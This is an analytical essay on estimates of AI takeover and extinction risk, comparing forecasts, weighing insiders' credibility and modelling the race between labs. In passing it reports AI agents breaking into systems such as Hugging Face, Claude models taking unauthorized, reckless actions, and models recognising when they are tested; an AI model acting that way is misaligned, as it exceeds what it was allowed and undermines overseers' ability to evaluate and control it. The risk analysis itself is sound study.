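|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, September | 4%; 15% | Loss of control | One year; three years | None |
| Christiano, November | "More like" 10% than 1% | AI takeover | One year | None |
| Christiano, November | About 50% | AI takeover | Not stated | Developers build AI as fast as they can |
| Hubinger, September | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None |
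| Hinton, September | About 10% | AI wipes out humanity | Perhaps ten years | None |
| Coxon, September | No figure ("could") | Things are "out of control" | By the end of 2027 | None |
| 59 AI safety leaders, February | Median 25% | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment | Before 2100 | None |

The unconditional figures cover different periods, so their sizes aren't directly comparable. Christiano's figure is only slightly higher than Hubinger's 10%, but Hubinger's covers ten years. Spread evenly, that is about 1% a year, or 3% over three years, a fifth of Christiano's figure. The 59 leaders' 25% is the largest figure, but spread evenly until 2100 it is about 0.4% a year.

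But hardly anyone expects the risk to be spread evenly over time. Hubinger worries about superintelligence, which doesn't exist yet. Nearly three-quarters of the leaders gave at least a 50% chance that AI will be able to automate most jobs by the end of 2035, so they presumably expect much of the risk to fall in the decades soon after that.

The difference between losing control and dying matters at least as much. Greenblatt, who helped METR investigate the Hugging Face breach, has guessed that an AI takeover would lead to human extinction within three centuries about a quarter of the time. If so, Christiano's 15% implies a risk of extinction a little under 4%, close to the 3% that Hubinger's minimum gives for the same three years. The two men may hardly disagree, but it's hard to be sure because Hubinger's "over 10%" has no upper limit.

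The leaders answered a broader question about extinction or disempowerment from any cause, so a nuclear war could count. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%. One of them put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was fairly likely and not necessarily bad. They were attending a summit on existential risk, so most presumably already thought the risk was serious.

Coxon's "could" can't be placed on a numerical scale, and two other figures that circulated in September are nearly as hard to place. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists Elon Musk's estimate, as high as 20%, beside Dario Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could mean many outcomes short of extinction.

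The word "catastrophic" can mislead in the same way. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes" within five years. The experts evidently meant something much milder than extinction, since 18 independent 10% chances of extinction would imply an 85% chance overall.

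### What depends on how fast developers go

Christiano's September figures were unconditional, meaning that they covered every way things might go, including a slowdown. He gave a conditional estimate in his Toronto lecture, which he and Wiblin published. He said that if people built AI "as quickly as we can in the easiest way we can", the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip". He hoped the real probability was much lower, because he didn't expect developers to build it in quite that way.

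A 50% risk of takeover if developers go as fast as they can is consistent with a 15% overall risk. Suppose there is a 22% chance that they go that fast, and the risk is 5% if they take more care. The overall risk is then 0.22 × 50% + 0.78 × 5%, or about 15%. If the chance of going at full speed were 60%, the overall risk would be 32%. The 22%, 60% and 5% are invented, but the calculation shows why Christiano says that any estimate depends on what people do.

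People easily lose such conditions when they repeat a number. Wiblin's introduction to the lectures gives a risk of perhaps 50% without "significant additional precautions", a condition that sounds much closer to how companies already behave. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) opens by saying that the odds of averting a takeover "over the next year or so" may be no better than a coin toss. That sentence leaves out the condition and adds a deadline that Christiano had not given for the coin flip.

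The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines its conditions more clearly. In May and June 2026 the institute asked experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's people within five years. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert put the risk at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median estimates were 1% and 10%. The institute describes rapid progress as raising the risk about fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase by 2030 is more than twelvefold.

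Christiano expects rapid progress, which explains only part of the gap between him and these experts. Even if AI progressed rapidly, a 1% chance of mass death by 2030 would be compatible with his 15% only if at most about one in 15 losses of control killed that many people in that time. But he thinks large-scale deaths are "reasonably likely" after a takeover. So the experts must also be more confident than he is that people would stay in control, or survive losing it.

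### Whether Christiano's estimate rose after September

In November Christiano told Patel that the risk of a takeover in the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He said it would be significantly more than 10% if developers moved at full speed without precautions that would slow them much. In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) presented the comparison between 10% and 1% as an estimate. Compared with the 4% in September, that estimate looks like a 2.5-fold increase in two months.

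Christiano may have raised his estimate from 4%, but his remark doesn't show that he did. He was choosing between 1% and 10%, and someone who still believed 4% could also have chosen 10% if they were thinking in ratios, as people often do with small probabilities. A risk of 4% is four times as large as 1%, while 10% is only two and a half times as large as 4%.

His reasons are better evidence that his estimate had changed. thezvi quotes him as saying that two developments in the previous two months had been "large updates" about how quickly things could go: AI's performance on research tasks in mathematics and computer science, and METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Evidence that AI is arriving sooner should raise a one-year estimate by a larger factor than a three-year one, since some of the danger moves from later years into the first. So his one-year estimate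 had probably risen above 4%, by an unknown amount.

It is unclear whether Christiano's three-year estimate changed. He opened his lecture by calling that risk "high" but didn't update the 15%. He also gave no estimate in September for AI built as fast as possible, so the 50% figure for that case may be a new view or one he already held. Saying that he went from 15% to 50% would compare an overall risk with the risk in one of the worst cases.

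His November numbers are consistent with each other. He gave superintelligence a one-in-three chance within a year if development did not slow. If people lost control in 60% of those cases, the risk would be 20%, which is "significantly more" than 10%. If there were also a 50% chance of a slowdown that removed most of the danger, the risk would fall to a little over 10%. Wilkins also quotes him as giving a "maybe 20 percent" chance that misalignment would make normal life impossible within a year, through death, enslavement or "collateral damage". That includes more outcomes than takeover, so its probability could well be higher.

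In 2023, Christiano gave similar numbers without the short deadlines. Fortune (2023) reported his estimate of a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die. He also spoke of "up to a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reached human level. By "doom" he presumably meant more than takeover. In an interview with Patel later that year, he gave a 15% chance of what was apparently extremely powerful AI by 2030, and a 40% chance by 2040.

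Multiplying a 15% chance of such AI by a 10–20% chance of a deadly takeover gives a 1.5–3% chance of a deadly takeover by 2030. In September 2026 he put the chance of loss of control by September 2029 at 15%, which is at least five times as high. People could survive a loss of control, but that difference seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. His shorter timelines probably explain most of it.

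### Probabilities without a base rate

The most common objection to all these numbers is that they are subjective, and Christiano concedes it. In Toronto he said that there was no quantitative model and no reference class (a set of similar past cases), and that any number was "an expression of someone's subjective opinion". Hinton said much the same to the BBC when he called 10% not unreasonable.

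Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, think this makes the numbers useless for policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they point out that insurers can count past car accidents and astronomers can calculate asteroid risk from physics, but nobody can do either for AI. If they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for evidence. But many people treat a p(doom), someone's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe, as if it had been calculated.

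They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. They worry that a government might impose costly restrictions, for example on companies that release their models openly, without being able to explain to those affected where the number came from.

Some forecasters have tried to estimate a base rate. *Forecasting AI overview* describes one attempt that uses historical catastrophes and extinctions as the reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such cases provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. They are right, and animal extinction rates are not much help in answering Christiano's question.

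An estimate is more useful when it is broken into parts that people can argue about. Christiano's 15% could come from a 40% chance of superintelligence within three years and a 37.5% chance of losing control of it. METR's finding about the pace of research is relevant to the first figure, and the behaviour of the Hugging Face agents is relevant to the second. Both figures would still be guesses, and a critic could reasonably halve each and arrive at about 4%.

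Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about legitimacy seems weaker. They hold that a state should not limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But the belief that superintelligence is safe enough to build is also controversial, and people who reject it would still face the consequences of building it. A government that does nothing because nobody can measure the risk has in effect judged the risk too small to justify acting.

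### Forecasts that nobody can score

The psychologist Philip Tetlock held forecasters accountable by having them predict something measurable by a set date, then waiting to see whether they were right. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, calls this "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is that everyone will die.

Survival would also be weak evidence of whose forecast was better. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.4%, and experts put it at 3%. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* discusses which group would be proved right if people were still alive in 2100. The superforecasters would have given survival a probability of 99.6% and the experts 97%, a ratio of 1.03, so survival would barely favour the superforecasters.

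Christiano's shorter deadlines make his claims somewhat easier to test. If people are still in control in September 2029, that will favour someone who said 1% over Christiano by a factor of 0.99/0.85, or about 1.16. The one-in-three chance of superintelligence is easier to test. If development doesn't slow and there is no superintelligence in November 2027, that will favour someone who said 2% by a factor of nearly 1.5.

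Forecasters can also predict smaller disasters, which would leave survivors to record the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Harford describes a project, which Tetlock has joined, in which AI systems forecast losses of at least a billion pounds or a thousand lives. The systems put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050.

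In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger compares forecasts of existential risk to the surveys of expected inflation that economists have run since the 1960s. Tracking estimates over time shows how beliefs respond to events, even while the outcome is unknown. It would be much easier to tell how far Christiano's views moved between September and November if he had answered the same question in both months.

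### Numbers that spread by imitation

Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* compares the estimates to a late-night dormitory conversation and describes a "very, very strange niche community" where everybody has a number. It suggests that people there may pick a figure partly because their colleagues have one. Axios offers a kinder explanation, that inside a lab 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Either way, a cluster of estimates near 10% is weaker evidence than it would be if each person had reached that figure independently.

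When Hinton agreed with Hubinger, he was judging a number that the BBC's interviewer had put to him. His own earlier estimates were 10–20%, so he wasn't simply copying it.

The figures also change as people repeat them. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), which warns readers against taking such numbers too seriously, correctly quotes Hubinger's estimate as covering "the next decade" but a few lines later gives the deadline as 2030. That cuts the period from ten years to about four, which makes the claim much more extreme.

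Researchers as a whole agree little about the size of the risk. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania cites a December 2024 survey in which a quarter of researchers put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more.

### The superforecasters' lower estimates

Superforecasters tend to be much less worried than Christiano. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a debate in April and May 2023 between 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 20%, and the sceptics put it at about 0.12%. After two months of discussion, the two groups were almost as far apart as before.

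This would count heavily against Christiano if skill at short-run forecasting carried over to questions like his, but so far there is little sign that it does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had known answers by the time of the analysis. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and a person's accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

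The superforecasters did worse on AI. On average, they had given a 9.7% probability to the progress that occurred on four benchmarks, while the experts had given 24.6%. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to one of the four, a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

Someone who misjudges how fast AI improves can still be right that people will stay in control of it. The forecasters also didn't generally underestimate technological progress, since both groups expected carbon capture and cheap hydrogen to arrive much sooner than they did. But anyone whose low estimate relied on AI improving slowly should have raised that estimate by now. The institute's more recent figures are better evidence for the sceptical side, because the experts who gave 1% by 2030 had been told to assume rapid progress.

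Another reason for caution, according to one of Hanania's readers, is that some optimistic forecasters probably expect governments to restrict the technology. Their low risk estimates would then be a poor argument against restricting it.

### Whether a risk of 1% would matter

Wiblin quotes Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, as saying that even a 1% chance of something "really, really bad" is unacceptable. The usual argument for this is that there are about 8.3 billion people, so a 1% chance of everyone dying is equivalent, in expected deaths, to the certain loss of 83 million lives, roughly the death toll of the Second World War.

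In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers makes a similar argument for reducing the risk. He calculates that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. He must mean 0.1 percentage points, because cutting a 10% risk by 0.1% of its value would save only about 830,000.

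Both calculations leave out what would be lost by reducing the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* includes forecasts that rapid progress could add ten years to life expectancy. About 60 million people die each year. If slowing AI by a year meant that each of them missed those ten years, 600 million years of life would be lost. If people alive today have about 40 years left on average, a 1% risk of extinction is an expected loss of about 3.3 billion years. On this count, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.2 percentage points.

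If losing control meant that everyone died, a delay would only have to reduce the risk from Christiano's September estimate of 15% to 14.8% to be justified. If the risk were 1%, the delay would have to remove about a fifth of it. At the sceptics' 0.12%, even removing all of the risk would not justify the delay. Another of Hanania's readers argued that 2% and 17% call for much the same policy. That seems right, but some serious people have given estimates low enough to call for a different one, so the size of the risk still matters.

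The answer also depends on what else people count. Someone who cares about future generations will accept a much longer delay, because extinction would prevent them from ever being born. Someone who expects companies to waste the extra year, or a more careless competitor to catch up, will want a shorter delay or none. Breakthrough Journal objects to using extinction as the standard, because a nuclear war started with the help of AI could kill billions and still leave survivors. The calculation is also too narrow for Christiano's warning, because it gives no weight to a future in which everyone lives but nobody can ever take back control.

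## How much weight statements by insiders deserve

Hardly anyone outside the labs can check a figure like Christiano's 15%, so most readers have to decide how much to trust the people who give such figures. That usually depends on whether those people mean what they say and whether they are in a position to know.

Hubinger wrote that he and his colleagues believe AI could kill everyone. His post is nearly conclusive evidence that people at Anthropic believe this, because he knows his own views and is well placed to know his colleagues'. It is much weaker evidence that the belief is true, because people at Anthropic, like everyone else, have never observed a superintelligence.

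### What a warning adds

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, that the danger is as great as the researchers say. Suppose also that a researcher is twice as likely to warn of the danger if it is great as if it is small. The warning then doubles the reader's odds to 2 to 19, which raises the probability from 5% to 2/21, or about 9.5%.

A second warning from someone equally reliable, who had reached the same view independently, would double the odds again and raise the reader's estimate of the chance that the danger is great to about 17%. But if the second person had the same training, friends and reading as the first, whatever persuaded one would probably have persuaded the other, even if it was wrong. After the first warning, the second might be only 1.1 times as likely if the danger is great as if it is small, which would raise the estimate to just over 10%.

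| Number of warnings | If all are independent | If each later one is only 1.1 times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 17% | 10% |
| 10 | 98% | 20% |

The September warnings are probably much closer to the right-hand column, because several of the researchers had professional ties to one another. Hubinger, Benton and Irving had written a paper together, Christiano had written one with Amodei, and Coxon had just left the company where Hubinger and Marks work.

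Even a ratio of two is too high for a warning that could have come from anyone at a large company. At a company with 3,000 employees, for example, each employee might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of resigning in public alarm this year if the danger is small, and a 2 in 1,000 chance if it is great. The chance of at least one such resignation would then be 95% or 99.8%, respectively. Hearing that somebody has resigned in alarm should therefore raise a reader's estimate of the probability that the danger is great from 5% to only about 5.2%. By this reasoning, the replies from Hubinger and Marks are better evidence than Coxon's thread, because few people at a company hold positions like theirs.

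The size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that the warning is true. Lichtenberg describes an "information cascade", in which people see that many others have endorsed a claim, assume those others know something, and copy them. Agreement then grows without any new evidence. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein describe a related "availability cascade", in which a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep hearing it. Either process can spread a true warning as easily as a false one.

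### What insiders are in a position to know

People who work with unreleased models learn how quickly AI is improving before the public does. Coxon told Axios that models recognising when they are being tested was once science fiction but is now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". This access matters more for Christiano's argument, which depends heavily on timing, than for the claim that superintelligence would kill people, which working with present models cannot settle.

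Some of what alarmed the insiders was also public. The journalist Peter Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that Coxon told *Wired* that incidents such as the Hugging Face breach had helped spur him to speak out. Anyone who has already raised their estimate of the risk because of the breach would count the same evidence twice by raising it again because the breach worried Coxon.

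Marks's remark that concern rises with seniority is some reason to take the warnings seriously, because senior staff see more internal results and may be worried by them. But Anthropic's founders were worried about AI before they started the company, and they would still be among its most worried people if they had learned nothing since. Marks was also giving an impression, not survey results. A company could test his explanation that inside information raises concern by asking new employees how large they think the risk is, then asking again after they have spent a year with its best models.

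Changes of mind are probably more informative than estimates, because a lifelong tendency to worry can explain a high estimate more easily than a change of mind. Hubinger wrote that self-improvement was happening faster than Anthropic had thought, and Christiano said in November that METR's findings had substantially changed his view of how fast things could go.

### Speaking at a cost

American courts sometimes accept second-hand reports of a statement that harmed the person who made it, on the theory that people rarely say such things unless they believe them. Hubinger's post seems to be such a statement, because he told the public that his employer had no plan for its most important problem while the company was preparing to sell shares. Peter Hall remarks that no public relations team would have approved the post.

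Coxon gave up more than Hubinger did. He resigned two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and told Axios that he had nothing left to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Axios contrasts him with researchers who resigned over safety after years in their jobs, presumably with their shares already vested. He still has some financial stake in AI, though, because he holds OpenAI shares. These might gain value if investors conclude that AI is extremely powerful, but would probably lose value if governments took his advice.

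These costs are good evidence that both men are sincere but no evidence that either is right, because people have given up far more than shares for false beliefs.

### The marketing charge

Both companies were approaching stock market listings in September. International Business Times reports that Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that she was "shocked" and that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing". Thomas Dekeyser of the University of Southampton, who has written a history of people refusing machines, told Rascoe (2026), in *Could AI kill us all?*, that talk of existential risk makes AI sound "ultrapowerful" and that this helps companies looking for "immense investment".

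The suspicion predates Coxon's thread. In June, *Anthropic AI warning dismissed by Trinity expert as ‘clever marketing trick’* (Brennan, 2026) reported Irish experts' doubts about the evidence behind an earlier warning from Anthropic.

The September posts are unlikely to be marketing, though it is reasonable to suspect that of a company's own announcements. A company would be unlikely to advertise its product by saying it has no plan to keep the product from killing its customers. Anthropic responded by defending its safety record, and *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* (Koopman, 2026) treats the warning as a problem for the listing. Wendy Hall herself later pleaded with investors not to put money into a company with such a "value system". Christiano was also writing about a significant risk of trouble in 2016, when there was no AI assistant to advertise.

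A subtler version of the charge, and one harder to answer, is that the researchers may be sincere but their employers may let them talk because it does little harm and makes the models sound powerful. This could explain why the public hears so much from Anthropic's safety staff, though it wouldn't make what they say any less likely to be true. It would weaken the argument that their warnings deserve weight because they go against their employer's interest. If nobody knows whether a warning raises or lowers the value of the shares, it isn't clearly against that interest.

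Dekeyser also objected that stories about rogue AI distract from AI companies and from present harms, such as data centres that strain water supplies and push up electricity bills. He may be right about that, but AI could still be about to escape control. He added that AI companies prefer to regulate themselves. That doesn't fit Christiano, who wrote that reducing the risk would take coordination within and between countries.

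### Worried people in worried jobs

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport says he thinks the insiders mean what they say, whereas others suspect marketing. Their sincerity is partly why he is so angry with them. He guesses that they believe their warnings because of a Silicon Valley ideology in which superintelligence will either save the world or destroy it, and that their companies are acting "outside market interest".

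Newport argues that the danger comes from a narrow class of agents, which have hacking tools, few safeguards and no human supervision, and which run for days without giving up. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI could stop developing them with almost no effect on projected revenue. He is probably right that the companies could do without the most dangerous combination of these features. But much of what they hope to sell is agents that work unsupervised for a long time, and such agents had just solved the Navier–Stokes problem for OpenAI.

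Newport also seems to misread Hubinger as talking about the kind of agent involved in the summer's attacks, when Hubinger feared the superintelligence that present models might lead to. Newport doesn't believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, and he says many computer scientists without ties to Silicon Valley agree. Their view is also testimony with a selection problem, because computer scientists who expect superintelligence soon have a strong reason to work where people are building it.

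His explanation does point to a weakness in the warnings. People who already fear AI are more likely to take jobs in AI safety, so a safety team would be full of worried people even if there was little to worry about. Seismologists presumably also chose their subject partly because they think earthquakes matter, and nobody discounts their warnings for that. But outsiders can check whether seismologists' fears are reasonable by looking at records of thousands of earthquakes, and they can't check Hubinger's that way because there is no such record of superintelligences.

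Selection also works in the other direction. One of Christiano's readers on LessWrong thought it unethical to do any technical work at OpenAI, and people who think so won't be on its staff. Coxon is also a partial exception, because he trained models rather than working on a safety team. So lab employees as a whole may be less inclined towards alarm than their safety teams, though it is hard to say by how much.

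### Nothing new to check

Coxon's comments to Axios about safety at Anthropic were mostly a prediction, and they identified no specific fault that investigators could examine. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help people justify pushing ahead. This is useful testimony about the mood inside the company, but an outsider can't easily confirm it.

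Employees probably have to keep some of their best evidence confidential, but readers can't give weight to evidence they haven't seen. They have better grounds for judging some related claims, which outsiders with access have since checked. METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report, for example, supported Hubinger's view that the present risk was low but raised doubts about the company's monitoring. A review like this deserves more weight than a statement from another worried employee, because the reviewers examined specific evidence and looked for reasons to disagree with the company.

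Security specialists who looked at the public evidence were calmer than Coxon. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, told Peter Hall that "the current incidents that we've had have generally been security incidents." He thought better security practices might be the more attainable place to start. He declined to predict the future and admitted that alignment looked much harder than his own work.

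Nidhi Aggarwal, chief product officer at another security company, HackerOne, was less reassuring. Security teams developed their methods against human attackers, who need sleep, and she pointed to what 10,000 agents could do together. She told Peter Hall that a group that clever and motivated would eventually find a way in.

Both work for companies that sell security, so one would expect them to see a security problem. They are still right that better isolation would have prevented much of the summer's damage. But that week Anthropic also blamed the Claude break-ins on the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness. Better isolation would not make a model less reckless, and recklessness would be much more dangerous in a stronger model.

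The specialists and the insiders disagree less than the headlines suggest, because Dinaburg was talking about present incidents and Hubinger about future systems. *Concerns over AI Corporations’ Safety Failures Reach Fever Pitch*, a statement from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, links the two by treating the break-ins as a sign of worse to come. It also presents Coxon's resignation as one of several departures over safety.

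### Christiano as a board member

Christiano's statement is the hardest of the insiders' to weigh. He has more expertise than almost anyone else who spoke up, but his new role affects what he can say. In notes below the statement on LessWrong, he said he had softened its tone because he was becoming a director.

If Christiano's position as a director made his statement milder than his opinion, his opinion is presumably at least as bleak as the statement, which should make readers slightly more worried about the risk. One reader suggested extrapolating to what he would otherwise have written, but outsiders can't tell how far to go. Another reader thought the post was already stark by Christiano's standards. His 4% and 15% figures may not be softened, since he mentioned only tone.

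Christiano's remarks about OpenAI deserve much less weight. He wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously its board and leadership were taking the issues. Almost any new director would say that, whether or not it was true, so it is hardly evidence of anything. He seems to have understood this, since he asked the world to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

In its announcement, the OpenAI Foundation called Christiano "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate" and said its governance was stronger with people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions. His past work supports that description, but a company controls who sits on its board, which is a reason to judge directors' independence by what they do.

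Some of the sharpest criticism came from other safety researchers. One, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, resigned from Constellation, a centre for AI safety research, over its links to Christiano's approach. The researcher thought that AI companies had captured much of the AI safety field, and took Christiano's new position as a commitment not to discuss those companies honestly. The researcher also wrote that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, "including both Paul and myself", to behave in "low-integrity ways". This admission goes against the researcher's own interest, so there is little reason to doubt that it is sincere, but it may not be true of Christiano.

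Other readers defended the appointment. One thought it reasonable for some thoughtful people to join powerful institutions and give up their public voice while others stayed independent. Another wondered why people have to choose. Christiano's government work raised a different worry. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reports criticism that AI companies hire senior officials to influence regulation. The recusals he promised in his government job partly address this criticism, but he could still influence general policy that affects OpenAI.

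### The 2021 agreement

In the most specific exchange, one reader wrote that they trusted Christiano to leave OpenAI's board and publicly say why if he concluded that he should. Another reader, Ben, replied that Christiano had presumably signed a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, when he left OpenAI in 2021, and had never mentioned it in public. The first reader conceded that this was evidence against Christiano's willingness to blow the whistle.

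When asked directly, Christiano confirmed that he had not addressed the matter publicly, and gave a timeline and an explanation. According to a summary cited by another reader, OpenAI's standard agreement also included a lifelong promise not to interfere with the company's relations with its employees, suppliers or investors, and people who admitted signing it could lose the value of their OpenAI shares. Christiano replied that he had signed the standard agreement but disagreed with the summary's legal and practical analysis. He said he had held no OpenAI equity when he joined the government and still held none. The reader who had first expressed trust in him found his explanation "pretty reasonable".

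*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post, raised the concern that people can't easily be trusted to evaluate a company they have promised not to criticise. It estimated that more than 500 former OpenAI staff might have signed non-disparagement agreements, and found only five who had publicly reported being released. It named Christiano, then head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, among several people with jobs overseeing AI who had signed or might have signed.

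By then OpenAI had told former employees in a memo that it would not enforce the terms, and that it would not cancel their vested equity whether or not they had signed. *openai fallout* quotes CNBC's report of the memo. Kelsey Piper, the journalist who had exposed the agreements, knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the notice, apart from people whose agreements were mutual. So OpenAI had probably released Christiano about two years before he joined its board.

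The old agreement is therefore weak evidence about whether his September warning was honest. In that warning he included OpenAI among the companies that were not on track, which a non-disparagement clause would discourage. The agreement matters more for interpreting his earlier silence. If he didn't criticize OpenAI publicly between 2021 and 2024, that was very weak evidence that he had no criticisms, because he had promised not to voice them, though readers didn't know about the promise.

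The same problem could return now that Christiano is a director, because a director who is satisfied and one who is losing every argument in private may both say nothing in public. If he resigned and explained why, as his reader expects him to do if necessary, outsiders would learn much more than they can from his staying.

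## What the researchers asked for and what was done

The researchers whose warnings drew the most attention wanted AI development to go more slowly, or at least wanted people to be able to slow it down, but none of them asked for it to stop at once. A company can slow down on its own, or several companies can agree on a pace. A government can make developers meet a safety standard, checked by outsiders, before they go further, or it can ban capability improvements for a while. Governments can also coordinate, because a law in one country doesn't bind developers in another.

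### Who asked for what

Pachocki asked for the most. He wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", and he hoped other companies would slow down voluntarily until shared safety bars were in place. He wanted these bars to be "widely mandated" and to cover continued development as well as releases. Auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. Three weeks later, he and 21 others, including Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, asked policymakers to put auditors inside the leading companies, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026).

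Christiano wanted roughly the same things, including slowdowns, common standards and coordination between countries, but he didn't say whether the standards should be law.

Coxon favoured pacing agreements between American companies and tentatively mentioned a temporary ban on improving capabilities. Marks attached the July staff letter to his thread but doesn't seem to have proposed a remedy of his own.

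### Why the companies keep going

Marks and Coxon both reported that people at the companies carry on partly because they think a less responsible competitor would otherwise lead. Spelled out, the argument is something like this:

1. Somebody will build superintelligence soon, whatever any one company does.
2. If a careful company stops, a less careful one will take the lead.
3. The chance that people keep control depends heavily on how careful the leader is.
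4. By staying in the race, the careful company adds less danger than it removes by leading.

So the careful company should keep going.

The first premise is plausible for any single company but not for all of them together. The July letter, reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure". But each company that keeps going because of that pressure gives its competitors the same reason to continue.

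If two companies each think the other is less careful, they can't both be right about the second premise. They may also misjudge how careful they are themselves. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that when OpenAI paused some training in August, Anthropic said its guardrails made such a pause unnecessary. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training too, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Still, some competitors do seem less inclined to slow down. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's August slowdown with Meta's acceleration.

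The third premise looks weakest if Hubinger and Christiano are right about alignment. If nobody knows how to align superintelligence, a careful developer will probably lose control of it too. Care would help mainly if the leader used its lead to stop and solve the problem before building anything more dangerous. But the closer its competitors are, the less time it has to do that. The leader's own racing encourages them to stay close, which also counts against the fourth premise.

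The race can trap even developers who would all prefer to go slowly. Suppose there are two, A and B. Each gets nothing if people lose control of AI. If people keep control, each values leading alone at 100, sharing the lead at 80 and coming second at 40, because it wants the profits or distrusts the other. Suppose also that the risk of losing control is 5% if both slow down, 20% if one races and 25% if both race. If both slow down, for example, each can expect 0.95 × 80, or 76. These numbers are invented, but they give the following payoffs:

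| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A gets 76, B gets 76 | A gets 32, B gets 80 |
| A races | A gets 80, B gets 32 | A gets 60, B gets 60 |

A and B each do better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 60, although both could have had 76. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies in July.

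The dilemma depends on how large the developers think the danger is. If one developer racing were enough to make the risk 30%, racing alone would be worth only 70, and each developer would rather slow down if it was sure the other would too. Their problem would then be trust, which is easier to solve. Anyone at these companies who believes the higher risk estimates should therefore find the case for racing less convincing.

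### When slowing alone helps, and what checking adds

A company acting alone can delay the most advanced AI by at most about the length of its lead. If it is six months ahead and pauses for four, the next big advance comes four months later and the company is still ahead. If it is only one month ahead and pauses for four, a competitor makes the advance after a one-month delay, and the other three months of the pause only let the competitor take the lead. That could increase the risk if the competitor is less careful.

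thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, suggested in September that Anthropic spend its lead in this way. It would hold back its next large models until the end of the year, unless a competitor caught up first. The suggestion was only about releases, so by itself it would not have slowed the work inside the company.

A company that slows down alone can achieve more than this if its competitors follow its example or depend on copying the leader's methods. Slowing down also removes any danger from the company's own models in the meantime. For example, OpenAI's agents couldn't have attacked Hugging Face if OpenAI hadn't been running them.

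Even if B promises to slow down, A would still get more by racing (80) than by slowing down too (76). Outside inspectors could change this if each developer would start racing again as soon as the inspectors caught the other cheating. A developer that cheated would then get 80 if it wasn't caught and 60 if it was. If the probability of being caught is p, it would average 80 − 20p, which is less than 76 when p is above 20%.

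So the inspectors wouldn't have to catch every cheat, but they would have to catch more of them if the developers cared more about winning outright. If sharing the lead were worth 70 to each developer instead of 80, p would have to be about 49%. The calculation also assumes that the inspectors catch a developer cheating before it has gained much, which might be difficult during an intelligence explosion.

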